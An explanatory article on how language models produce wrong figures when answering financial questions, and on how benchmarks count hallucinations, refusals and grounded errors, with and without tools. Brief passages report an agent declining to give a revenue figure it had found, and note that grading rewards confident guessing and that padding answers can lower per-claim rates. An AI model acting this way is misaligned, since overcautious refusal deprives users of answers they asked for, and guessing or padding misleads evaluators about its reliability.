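# Hallucination in Numerical Question Answering over Financial Data, and Whether External Tools Reduce It

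## What a numerical question over financial data asks of a model

Numerical question answering over financial data means answering questions such as "What was the company's revenue last year?" or "How much interest will this deposit earn?" with a number. Analysts, investors and bank customers now put these questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models often answer correctly, but sometimes they give a wrong figure in equally confident wording. A common remedy is to connect the model to outside programs that look up the figures or do the arithmetic.

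A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text does not label statements as true or false. The trained model can therefore write a fluent sentence about a company's revenue even when it does not have the figure.

The figures come largely from company filings. Most US public companies must file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and a shorter report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. Anyone can read the filings on the SEC's EDGAR website. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, explains their contents. In the annual report, Item 8 contains the audited financial statements and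 their notes, and Item 7 contains management's discussion of the results, so figures appear in both tables and prose. The company's chief executive and finance chief must certify that the filings are accurate, but the SEC does not vouch for them. A model that copies a figure correctly from a 10-K has therefore matched the company's own account, which studies of wrong numbers generally treat as the truth.

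Each filing covers a fiscal period, the company's reporting year or quarter, which need not match the calendar. The US company McKesson, for example, ends its fiscal year on 31 March. Sources also name fiscal years differently. According to BetterInvesting's *Why does the fiscal year seem out of date?*, the data firm Morningstar labels any fiscal year that ends between January and May with the previous calendar year, so McKesson's year to 31 March 2016 appears as 2015. Other sources use the calendar year in which the fiscal year ends and would call the same twelve months 2016.

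Companies also submit their figures in XBRL, a computer-readable format. According to the SEC's *EDGAR XBRL Guide* (2024), every numeric fact in XBRL belongs to one company, one concept (such as revenue), one period and one unit, and may have further dimensions, such as region. In an example from the guide, a company has 2025 revenue of $10 million in Bermuda and $20 million worldwide, and both are "2025 revenue". A number is the wrong answer if it fails to match the question on even one of these points.

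A model can receive such figures in several ways. The simplest is to paste the relevant page into its input. In retrieval, a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the input before the model answers. A tool is a program outside the model that the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter that runs calculations, or a database query. Some tools query structured data and return a stored value for a named company, metric and period. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested models with three such tools from Daloopa, the financial data company that employs both Kim and Huang. The first turns a company's name into an identifier, the second lists the metrics available for that company, and the third fetches the values for chosen periods. The tools were connected to the models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for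 linking models to tools and databases.

An agent is a model that decides, over several steps, which tools to call and when to stop. Its harness is the program that runs it and determines its tools, instructions and context, so two agents built on the same model can perform quite differently. A trace is the full record of an agent's calls and what they returned. Researchers read traces to find where an answer went wrong.

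### Five steps and a worked example

Take an invented company whose financial year ends in March and which names each year by that final month.

| Fiscal year | Months covered | Revenue (million) | Operating income (million) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | April 2021 – March 2022 | 400 | 44 | 11.0% |
| 2023 | April 2022 – March 2023 | 480 | 60 | 12.5% |
| 2024 | April 2023 – March 2024 | 520 | 52 | 10.0% |

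The question is how the company's operating margin changed in fiscal 2023. The SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) defines operating margin as income from operations divided by net revenues. Investors calculate this ratio from the statements because the statements do not show it, so the last column of the table may not appear anywhere in the company's filings. The margin was 44 / 400 = 11.0% in fiscal 2022 and 60 / 480 = 12.5% in fiscal 2023, so it rose by 1.5 percentage points.

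Answering a numerical question over financial data takes five steps: interpret the question, obtain the figures, select the right ones, calculate, and report the result. *FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task similarly, but into four stages, because it combines obtaining and selecting. Its example is a question about IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets between 2019 and 2021. A system has to know the formula, find both amounts for each of the three years, divide three times and pick the smallest result. A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong.

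A model can misunderstand the question before it uses any data. For example, it might mistake the question about the invented company's operating margin for one about operating income, and reply that operating income rose by 16 million, or about 36%. Both figures are correct, but they don't answer the question. In *FinSAgent* (2026), a study of question answering on SEC filings, misunderstood questions accounted for up to 31% of one comparison system's errors.

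Next the model needs two revenues and two operating incomes. Without a filing or a tool, it may have none of them. It may still reply that the margin "rose from 14.2% to 15.1%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points". The subtraction is right, and the direction happens to be right, but the model made up both margins.

A model with access to the figures must still choose the right ones. Suppose it queries a database that labels each fiscal year by the calendar year in which it starts, so that the company's fiscal 2023 is labeled 2022. If the model requests 2023 and 2022, it gets the margins for fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2023, which are 10.0% and 12.5%, and reports a fall of 2.5 percentage points for the wrong year. Kim and Huang found this mismatch in Daloopa's database, where "2022FY" covers April 2022 to March 2023 and an agent looking for that year asked for "2023FY". Choosing the wrong line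 item also leads to a wrong answer, and their agents sometimes fetched gross production when the question was about net production.

Selecting the right figure probably gets harder as the number of periods grows. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about SEC filings and found that accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions that follow one company over several years than on questions about a single document. It links the drop partly to mismatched periods, but the multi-year questions also require more synthesis, so picking the wrong year cannot explain all of it.

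Once the model has the right four figures, it still has to divide twice and then subtract in the right order. If it subtracts the later margin from the earlier one, it gets 11.0 − 12.5 = −1.5 and wrongly reports that the margin fell by 1.5 points. In real filings, one amount may also be in billions and another in millions, so the model has to convert them to the same unit before combining them.

The last step is to state the result in the right unit. If a margin moves from 11.0% to 12.5%, it rises by 1.5 percentage points, or by 13.6% in relative terms (1.5 / 11.0 = 0.136). Both descriptions are correct, but it would be wrong to say that the margin rose by 13.6 percentage points, because that implies a margin of 24.6%, nearly twice the real one.

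Much later research on these steps relies on one dataset, *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Eleven finance professionals wrote its 8,281 questions and answers using pages from the earnings reports of large US companies in the S&P 500 between 1999 and 2019. For each question, they also wrote the calculation as a short program and marked the sentences or table rows that support it. The page comes with the question, so the model never has to search for the right filing. The best system of 2021 answered 61% of the test questions correctly, compared with 91% for finance experts on a sample of the dataset.

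The errors a model makes depend a good deal on whether it is given the relevant page with the question. FinQA supplies the page. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, sorted the FinQA errors that three small models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, repeated in all eight reruns of a question. Depending on the model, 38% to 53% of these were calculation errors, in which the right inputs appeared in the model's working but the result was wrong. In another 27% to 38%, at least one of the right inputs was missing. Yang and colleagues had their systems find the data on the web. Most models got more than 70% of the formulas right, but the best system reached only about 40% on final answers, and the main bottleneck was collecting the data. The models and questions in the two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but a good FinQA score is weak evidence that a system can find the right filing.

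### Hallucination, grounded error and refusal

The wrong answers about the invented company are of two kinds. The rise from 14.2% to 15.1% is a hallucination, a false figure or claim that a model presents as fact although the available evidence does not support it. The fall of 2.5 points and the reply about operating income are grounded errors, wrong answers that faithfully repeat a real source figure or compute from one. An answer is grounded if a reader can trace its figures to data that the model had or fetched, or to a calculation on such data, even if the answer is wrong. A response with no figure in it is a refusal, whether the model replies that it does not have the company's accounts or an agent searches for a while and gives up.

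The boundaries between these are not always clear. If the invented margins had happened to match the real ones, the answer would have been correct but unsupported. An arithmetic error, such as 60 / 480 = 13.0%, uses real figures but produces one that no source contains. *FinSAgent* puts arithmetic errors and data from the wrong fiscal period in two separate classes, both distinct from hallucination.

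Other authors use the word much more broadly. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", which would cover every wrong answer in the example. Wang applies the term to all confidently wrong answers, including those that a model computed from the right page. This includes some refusals, because if a model consistently replies over eight reruns that the filing lacks a figure, the grading program counts that answer as confident and wrong.

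The narrower sense is worth keeping because the three outcomes affect users differently. If the model refuses to answer, a lender deciding whether to renew the company's loan has to open the 10-K herself. The invented answer makes the company look more profitable than it is, but she can easily catch it by checking the filing, since no figures there produce 14.2% or 15.1%. The grounded error makes an improving business look like a deteriorating one, and it is harder to catch because 12.5% and 10.0% both follow from the company's accounts. Checking them may reassure her unless she notices that they belong to the wrong pair of years. Wang argues that tone matters too, since a hedged answer invites scrutiny while a confident one gets past automated filters and the reader's own judgement.

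Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong figure does. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that is not specific to finance. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 22% and 24%, but the first model declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the second declined 1% and got 75% wrong. Kim and Huang also score refusals as incorrect. In one of their cases, the agent's web search returned the figure the user wanted, in a snippet that read "Q3 2024 revenue: $45.2 billion". The agent replied that it could not verify the figure and recommended the company's investor relations page. The user would have lost a few minutes, but the agent received the same mark as if it had made up the number.

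## How hallucination is counted

Researchers usually sort a system's responses into right, wrong and refused, but they calculate a "hallucination rate" from these totals in at least four ways. Suppose a system receives N questions, answers C correctly and W wrongly, and refuses R. Some researchers subtract accuracy (C/N) from 100%, which counts every refusal as a hallucination. Others divide the number of wrong answers, W, by all N questions, by the C + W questions the system attempted, or by the W + R questions it did not answer correctly.

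How hallucination is counted can determine whether tools appear to help. In an invented test of 100 questions, a system without tools gets 20 right, gets 25 wrong, and refuses to answer 55. With tools, the same system gets 90 right, gets 9 wrong, and refuses to answer 1.

| Rate | Formula | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% minus accuracy | (W + R) / N | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong over all questions | W / N | 25% | 9% |
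| Wrong over attempted | W / (C + W) | 56% | 9% |
| Wrong over not-correct | W / (W + R) | 31% | 90% |

Three of the rates fall sharply with tools, but wrong over not-correct rises from 31% to 90%, even though the system gives 16 fewer wrong answers. This rate excludes correct answers, so its denominator falls from 80 questions to 10 with tools, and the system answers nine of those ten wrongly instead of refusing. The rate can rise even when a tool adds no wrong answers. If a tool turned 50 of the 55 refusals without tools into correct answers and changed nothing else, the rate would be 25 / 30, or 83%.

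Refusal rates this high do occur in practice. When Kim and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 only web search, it gave up on 55% of their questions, either by declining to answer or by searching until time ran out.

### What each rate measures

Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena (2026), in *CIFQA*, tested systems on questions about a bank's fixed deposits. They subtract accuracy from 100% and call the result the "arithmetic hallucination rate". The name is misleading because the rate includes every incorrect answer. If a system picks the wrong interest rate from the bank's table and then calculates correctly, it has made a grounded error, but they count it as an arithmetic hallucination. Their percentages also suggest that some answers earned half marks, although their definition makes each answer either correct or a hallucination. The best system's accuracy of 95.54% on 101 questions works out to 96.5 correct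 answers.

Wrong over all questions is the chance that a user's question gets a wrong answer. OpenAI and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) both call this figure the hallucination rate, though the paper cautions that it does not capture every type of hallucination. The same paper also reports wrong over attempted, which is the chance that an answer the system gives is wrong. Statisticians call this selective risk. Wrong over all questions equals selective risk times coverage, the share of questions that the system attempts. In the invented test without tools, that is 56% × 45% = 25%.

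Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is the relevant rate for a lender who already has a figure from the system. A bank that wants to know how many wrong figures its customers will see needs the share of all questions answered wrongly. But a system can reduce that share to zero by refusing every question, so it means little unless the number of refusals is reported with it.

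Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a guess can raise it but can't lower it. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini almost never refused, while gpt-5-thinking-mini refused about half the questions. On 100% minus accuracy, o4-mini looks slightly better, at 76% against 78%. On all the other rates it looks much worse: its wrong answers were 75% of all questions against 26%, 76% of attempted ones against 54%, and 99% of those not answered correctly against 33%. Similarly, in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both got 38.8% right, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma, which refused less often, on 59%.

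Wrong over not-correct is the least intuitive of the four, and a prominent public leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses it. The firm asks models 6,000 factual questions in fields such as business, law and health, without tools, and tells them to answer only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all incorrect, partially correct and refused responses. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, keeps this definition. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare agents, also divides wrong answers by all the questions the system did not get right.

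The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the correct one. It is useful for comparing models that all work from memory, but readers easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business*, defined it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and in the same passage gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. Under that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, multiply the published rate by the share not answered correctly. For this model, that is 88% of 46%, or about 40%.

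The same conversion works for any model on the leaderboard. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had 39% accuracy, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, and Grok 4 about 39%.

Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score by subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones and dividing by the number of questions. A refusal counts as zero. The invented system's net score rises from −5 to 81 when it gets its tools. Jackson and colleagues point out the drawback that a model that refused every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score, Claude Fable 5.1 on accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon on the hallucination rate.

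All these measures treat every wrong number alike. Suppose the hypothetical system made up all 25 of its wrong figures when it had no tools, and with tools took all nine of its wrong figures from the wrong fiscal year. Hallucinations in the narrow sense would fall from 25 to zero, but nine grounded errors would appear, which a user would find harder to catch. The totals of right, wrong and refused answers don't show this change, so someone has to check where each number came from.

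### Divergence scores from a judge model

Some studies use a second language model, known as a judge, to score each answer instead of counting hallucinations. In *Time Series Augmented Generation for Financial Applications*, Kolonin, Glushchenko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 questions about cryptocurrency trading. They wrote an expected response to each question, and a judge scored from 0 to 1 how far the model's response diverged from it. They call the average of these scores the "hallucination rate".

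They also checked whether the model called the right tool with the right settings, and asked the judge for a separate accuracy score. GPT-4o scored 1.00 for tool calls, 0.65 for accuracy and 0.02 for hallucination. An accuracy of 0.65 would normally suggest that about a third of the answers were wrong, while a hallucination score of 0.02 suggests that almost none were. Neither score is a count of wrong numbers, and the judge probably took points off the accuracy score for differences in wording or detail.

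The judge came from DeepEval, a package for testing language models. According to its maker, Confident AI, the hallucination metric is the number of reference texts that an answer contradicts, divided by the total number of reference texts. A refusal contradicts nothing, so it would presumably score a perfect 0. DeepEval's own documentation puts "aligned" texts in the numerator instead, which would make higher scores better, so readers of other studies that use the metric have to check whether higher or lower is better. Kolonin and colleagues treat lower as better, consistent with the first formula.

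The judge's independence is also in question, because the judge was Qwen2 7B, one of the models being tested. Qwen2 7B ranked first on judged accuracy with 0.66, just ahead of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had the better hallucination score.

Other studies do not score the answer. *FinMCP-Bench* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's tool calls against a reference list, on the grounds that open-ended financial requests have no standard answer. It measures what share of the needed tools the model called, what share of the model's calls were needed, and how often the calls matched the reference exactly. A model could get full marks on all three measures and still misreport the figure a tool returned.

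### Auditing an answer claim by claim

Many real requests have no single correct answer. "Analyze the fundamentals of this company" calls for a page or more of text that may contain dozens of figures. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) checks each factual claim in such answers separately. It tests 18 agent configurations on 230 requests from real users. Each configuration combines a model, a harness and a setting for how much the model reasons.

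First, a language model splits the response into claims that someone could check independently. Each claim contains one value, event, source attribution or causal mechanism. A numerical claim must name the company, the metric and the value, and it keeps any unit, currency and period given in the response. The model leaves out forecasts, opinions and recommendations, and does not judge whether the claims are true.

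An auditing agent then searches the complete trace for support. Tool outputs and retrieved text count as support, and so does a calculation if its inputs appear in the trace. The answering model's own reasoning does not count, since otherwise a model could support a claim by repeating it. A claim is grounded if the evidence matches it on every important point, including the company, the unit and the period.

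Next, the auditor checks whether the claim is true. It can reuse reliable material from the trace. If that material is missing, insufficient or contradictory, it looks for outside evidence, preferably official documents and primary data. It has to open a source before relying on it, because a search snippet counts only as a lead. It may mark a claim as refuted only if evidence for the same period directly contradicts the claim. If it finds no evidence either way, the claim stays unverified.

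The two checks produce four outcomes, and Zhou and colleagues give an example of each.

| Outcome | Support in the trace | Verdict on truth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any | Inflation averaged roughly 3% over 1915–1970 |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | True | Cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and investors' required return |
| Unverified | No | Unsettled | Core property yields 5–5.5% when debt is expensive |
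| Hallucinated | No | False | Pop Mart's shares were up 16.6% for the year |

The agent wrongly reported a gain in Pop Mart's shares, even though the data in its trace showed a loss. A report in the trace put the shares at HK$153.7, down 18% for the year, which implies a starting price of about HK$187. A later closing price, also in the trace, was HK$155.1, about 17% below the starting price.

The inflation figure is also false, but the agent found it in someone's reading notes on Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor*. In the book, the historical average is about 2.5%, and 3% is an assumption about the future. Since the notes support the claim, the audit classes it as a grounded error, and the hallucination rate leaves it out. Across the 18 configurations, the auditor refuted 231 grounded claims. The hallucination rate also leaves out true statements that don't answer the question.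 If a user asked about the operating margin and the agent correctly reported operating income, the claim would pass both checks. Zhou and colleagues handle such failures with a separate list of scoring criteria for each question.

Claims need to be checked for both grounding and truth. If Zhou and colleagues had counted every ungrounded claim as a hallucination, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the flagged claims, depending on the configuration, would have been false alarms, because the auditor found them to be true. The share was highest for GPT-6 Astra in the Codex CLI harness, which often stated correct facts without looking them up. Checking only for truth would not distinguish the invented Pop Mart gain from the copied inflation figure. Both are false, but the first error has to be fixed in the model and the second in its sources.

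To validate the audit, Zhou and colleagues had senior financial experts label samples of claims without knowing which model had made them. Two experts labelled each claim, and a third settled disagreements. The auditor agreed with the final label on 92.33% of 2,126 claims when checking against the trace, and on 91.62% of 1,372 claims when checking for truth. The experts agreed with each other about as often, on 93.13% and 90.31% of claims, respectively.

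That is good agreement, but hallucinations make up no more than 2.38% of claims in any configuration, so an auditor could miss most of them and still agree with the experts on the great majority of claims. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.81 and 0.82, which rules out an auditor that merely gives the most common verdict. But kappa covers all the verdicts, so it doesn't separately measure mistakes on the few false claims. The evaluators also recheck every refutation against the saved evidence and withdraw it if the evidence doesn't contradict what the response actually said. This removes false alarms but can't catch hallucinations that the auditor missed.

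Zhou and colleagues add the unverified claims to the hallucinated ones to get an upper bound on the hallucination rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, the hallucination rate was 0.09% of claims and the upper bound was 2.50%. For Seed-2.1-pro in a harness called Trae Work, the figures were 2.13% and 28.13%. That agent's trace was incomplete, and the audit can find support only in what the harness saved. If an agent repeats a false figure from a tool and the tool's output is missing from the trace, the audit will class a grounded error as a hallucination.

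### From claims to responses

A low hallucination rate per claim can still mean that many responses contain a hallucination. If each claim independently has probability p of being a hallucination, a response with n claims contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 40, this is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%, or about one response in three.

In practice errors tend to cluster, so the formula overestimates the share of responses that contain a hallucination. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the Pi harness, hallucinated in 0.62% of its claims and made about 127 claims per response. The formula predicts that 55% of its responses would contain a hallucination, but the audit found one in 42%. Some requests probably lead an agent to make several errors, while many others lead to none.

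The two rates can also rank systems differently. In another harness, WorkBuddy, the same DeepSeek model hallucinated in 0.92% of its claims, a higher rate than in Pi. But it made only about 42 claims per response, and 27% of its responses contained a hallucination, a lower rate than in Pi. The rate per response is more useful to a reader who may act on any figure in the response. The rate per claim better shows how reliable an individual figure is, although an agent can lower it by padding its answer with facts that are easy to get right.

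Tools can affect this comparison, because an agent with more data may write more. Zhou and colleagues sorted the responses of the model Kimi K3 by number of claims. From the quarter with the fewest claims to the quarter with the most, the share of responses with at least one hallucinated or unverified claim rose from 43% to 81%, while the share of all claims that were hallucinated or unverified stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. The longer answers would look much less reliable if a study reported only the share of responses.

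### When a number counts as right

All these rates depend on how someone decides whether a number matches the correct one. Parekh and colleagues allow a difference of one rupee, which is 0.2% of 500 rupees in interest but only 0.0002% of 500,000 rupees. A strict limit makes sense for a deposit, where the bank pays an exact amount, but it treats a two-rupee rounding difference as the same kind of error as an invented figure.

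A percentage tolerance can also lead a grader to accept a figure from the wrong year, since figures from neighboring years are often close. The invented company from the worked example had revenue of 480 million in fiscal 2023 and 520 million in fiscal 2024. With a tolerance of 10%, a grader would accept the 2023 figure as the answer for 2024, because it is only 7.7% too low. The grader would then miss the kind of grounded error that database tools tend to cause.

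Artificial Analysis has a separate grade, "partially correct", for answers that are rounded too much. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not the numerator, so a model that rounds too much gets a lower hallucination rate than one that gives precise but wrong answers.

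Differences in units and signs also make answers harder to compare. "$1.5 billion" and "1,500 million" are the same amount, and accountants often write negative numbers in parentheses. Kim and Huang gave their judge model, GPT-5.2, detailed instructions for such cases. If a response contains several numbers, the judge selects the one that fits the period and unit in the question, giving numbers in tables priority over those in the text. It converts units before comparing, and it treats "£13.5 million (cash outflow)" as −13.5 million because "outflow" indicates a negative amount.

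The judge still made mistakes. Kim and Huang reviewed by hand all 524 answers it had marked wrong for agents with database tools, and found that 13 (2.5%) were right. Most involved signs, inconsistent rounding, or responses that gave the number in several formats. They corrected these scores but did not check the roughly 3,500 answers the judge had marked right. If it had been wrong about 2.5% of those as well, almost 90 wrong answers would have passed as correct. The true share could be much lower. But reviewing only the answers marked wrong can raise measured accuracy, not lower it, so the published figures may be somewhat too high.

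The reference answers can be wrong too. In the same review, Kim and Huang traced 22 failures to mistakes in the source data, such as mislabeled entries.

A benchmark needs a separate rule for identifying refusals. *MedMemoryBench* searches for phrases such as those saying that the available information is insufficient. A financial agent might write that the information for 2025 is insufficient but that revenue was 480 million in 2024. A phrase search could class this as a refusal, while a grader looking for a number could class it as a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis uses a judge model to decide whether an answer is a refusal, and chose the model by comparing several candidates with human graders.

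A judge may also give higher scores to answers from its own model family. Zhou and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to score the quality of all the responses, and four of the 18 agents ran on that same model. To test for this bias, they had an unrelated model repeat the scoring for 100 questions. The estimated advantage for the DeepSeek agents was 0.11 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test covered the quality scores but not the claim audit.

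### What a fair test of a tool holds fixed

To find out what a tool contributes, a researcher has to run the same system with and without it. The model, questions, instructions, reasoning setting, time limit, other tools and scoring rule should all stay the same, though few studies manage this completely.

Kim and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the same 500 questions with web search alone and with web search plus the database tools. The database tools are therefore the main difference between each model's two sets of results. Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret because the web search tools differ. Claude's returned only short snippets, whereas OpenAI's and Google's could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. Kim and Huang also drew the questions from the database that the tools query, so the tools always had the answer. A user whose company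 or metric is missing from the database will see a smaller benefit.

Parekh and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much the calculation programs alone helped. Their system combines a Llama model, a sequence of specialized prompts refined on 21 practice questions, and a set of calculation programs. They compared it with GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received a single prompt with the formulas and interest rates. They write in one place that these three models ran in their normal chat interfaces with access to tools, and in another that the models answered without external computation. If the models could run code, the comparison was between two kinds of tool use. To isolate the effect of the calculation programs, they would need to switch them off and have the same Llama model do the arithmetic.

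A test can also be unfair because of what it measures. Kolonin and colleagues report that models without tools had "zero Match Accuracy", but this score depends on calling the right tool with the right settings, so a model without tools gets zero however good its answers are. They add that these models had very low judged accuracy and a high hallucination rate, which is more relevant, but they leave the numbers out of their table.

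Tools may also change which questions a system attempts. In the invented test, the system answered 45 questions without tools, presumably the ones it found easiest, and 99 with them. The ratio of wrong answers to attempted questions therefore compares two different sets of questions. It is better to follow each question through both runs. The nine questions that the system got wrong with tools might all be ones it also got wrong without them, in which case the tools only helped. If it had instead refused all nine without tools, then the tools removed 25 wrong answers but introduced nine new ones, and the user would have been better off with a refusal on those nine.

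The test also needs enough questions. If a system gets 9 of 100 questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 percentage points, so a second system with 14 wrong answers may be no worse. With 500 questions, the margin shrinks to about ±2.5 points. Kolonin and colleagues used 100 questions, and Parekh and colleagues had 101 that required calculation. Tests of that size can detect a large effect of tools but can't reliably distinguish systems that differ by a few points.

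## Why a model without data states wrong numbers with confidence

A model without a filing or a tool has to produce a company's revenue from its parameters, the numerical values set during training. Given the text so far, the parameters determine how likely each possible next word or digit is. The model builds its answer by repeatedly choosing among the likely ones, rather than by looking up the figure in a table of companies and years.

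Suppose a model is completing the sentence "In fiscal 2023 the company's revenue was". If the training text repeated the figure many times, the model assigns almost all the probability to its digits and reproduces it. If the figure appeared once or never, the model may still have learned that the company is a mid-sized manufacturer and that such companies have revenues of a few hundred million dollars. The probability then spreads over a plausible range, perhaps $300 million to $700 million. But the sentence needs a single figure, so the model writes "$450 million", and the wording doesn't show that $430 million was almost as likely.

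A model can also recall a fact but get its date wrong. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models' recall of 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi. In one case, about a music chart, a model recalled the right song but did not match it to the right date. The financial equivalent would be giving the invented company's 2024 revenue, 520 million, as its 2023 revenue. That figure appears in a filing, but the model had no filing to read, so the answer is a hallucination rather than a grounded error.

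### Rare facts and the error rate

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, showed that the training method causes some of these errors even if the training text contains no false statements. Their proof applies to the base model, which has learned to imitate text but has not yet been trained further to act as a chatbot.

They start from an easier task than writing, which is to sort statements into true and false. Half of the statements come from the training text, so they are true, and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. A base model can do this sorting. If there are |E| plausible false statements, it accepts a statement as true when it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of false statements that the model writes then has a lower limit:

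error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text.

The sorter can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model writes false statements. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so accepting many of them means that the model often writes them. If the sorter rejects true statements that make up, say, 30% of the text, the model gives 30% of its probability, to within δ, to rejected statements. Each rejected statement has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the true ones account for at most |V|/|E| of the total, and false statements account for the rest.

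For a fact that follows no pattern and never appeared in the text, the sorter can do no better than guess at random. It is then wrong half the time, and the lower bound on the model's own error rate approaches 100%. The |V|/|E| term reduces this bound only slightly, because there are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, and a large company's revenue has even more plausible wrong values.

Alan Turing found that the share of examples in a sample that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next example will be new. So if 20% of the revenue statements in the training text concern a company and year that appear nowhere else, about 20% of further revenue questions from the same source will concern figures the model has never seen. OpenAI therefore expects a base model to get at least about 20% of such questions wrong. This limit would hold even if the model had memorized every figure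 it saw once, because the errors come from the figures it never saw.

The exact result subtracts a few terms from this share. With N training examples, a share s of facts seen once, and at least |E| plausible wrong answers to each question, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

For 10 million revenue statements, a 20% share and 1,000 wrong values, the lower limit is 20% − 0.2% − 4.2% = 15.6%, less δ. With only 200,000 statements, the third term grows to about 24%, which pushes the limit below zero, so the formula no longer guarantees any errors. It is therefore more useful for huge training sets than for small groups of facts.

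The proof also depends on assumptions that fit birthdays better than revenues. It treats each right answer as an independent random draw that can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors and that users ask about the same mix of facts as the text covers. OpenAI argues that false statements in the text, or several ways to state a fact, would only increase the errors. But related answers can reduce them, because a company's revenue in one year is a good guide to the next. A model that has memorized 480 million for 2023 can guess a figure near 520 million for 2024, and a lenient grader will accept it. The limit is therefore most convincing for exact figures about companies that rarely appear in the training text.

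The seen-once result extends a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, has no independent notion of truth. The framework defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the kind of text used for training. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" if it stated a correct revenue figure that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version uses true and false in their ordinary sense, but it still covers only errors that someone could judge from the question and the answer. It doesn't cover the mistake a model makes when it answers for a different fiscal 2023 from the one the user means.

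Some writers have concluded from such results that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI replies that this is true only of calibrated base models. A program that looks up stored answers, uses a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. It can do this because it does not imitate ordinary text, in which people seldom write that they don't know a company's revenue. Further training can also make a chatbot say "I don't know" more often instead of guessing, as gpt-5-thinking-mini's frequent refusals on SimpleQA suggest.

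### Why ordinary grading rewards a guess

Even if training can teach a model to refuse, models still guess confidently. OpenAI attributes this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model with even a 5% chance of being right gains 0.05 points on average by answering, and cannot lose any.

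The remedy it proposes is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering therefore beats refusing exactly when c is greater than t. Ordinary grading deducts nothing for a wrong answer (t = 0), so answering is better whenever there is any chance of being right.

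Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 40 of 100 revenue questions, and its best guess on each of the other 60 has a 10% chance of being right. If it answers every question, it will get 46 right and 54 wrong on average.

| Threshold t | Deduction for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it refuses the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 46 | 40 |
| 50% | 1 | −8 | 40 |
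| 75% | 3 | −116 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | −440 | 40 |

The OpenAI paper gives the deduction at 75% as 2, but its formula yields 3. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put the guessing model six points ahead, even though it gives 54 wrong figures and the other model gives none. Artificial Analysis' net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

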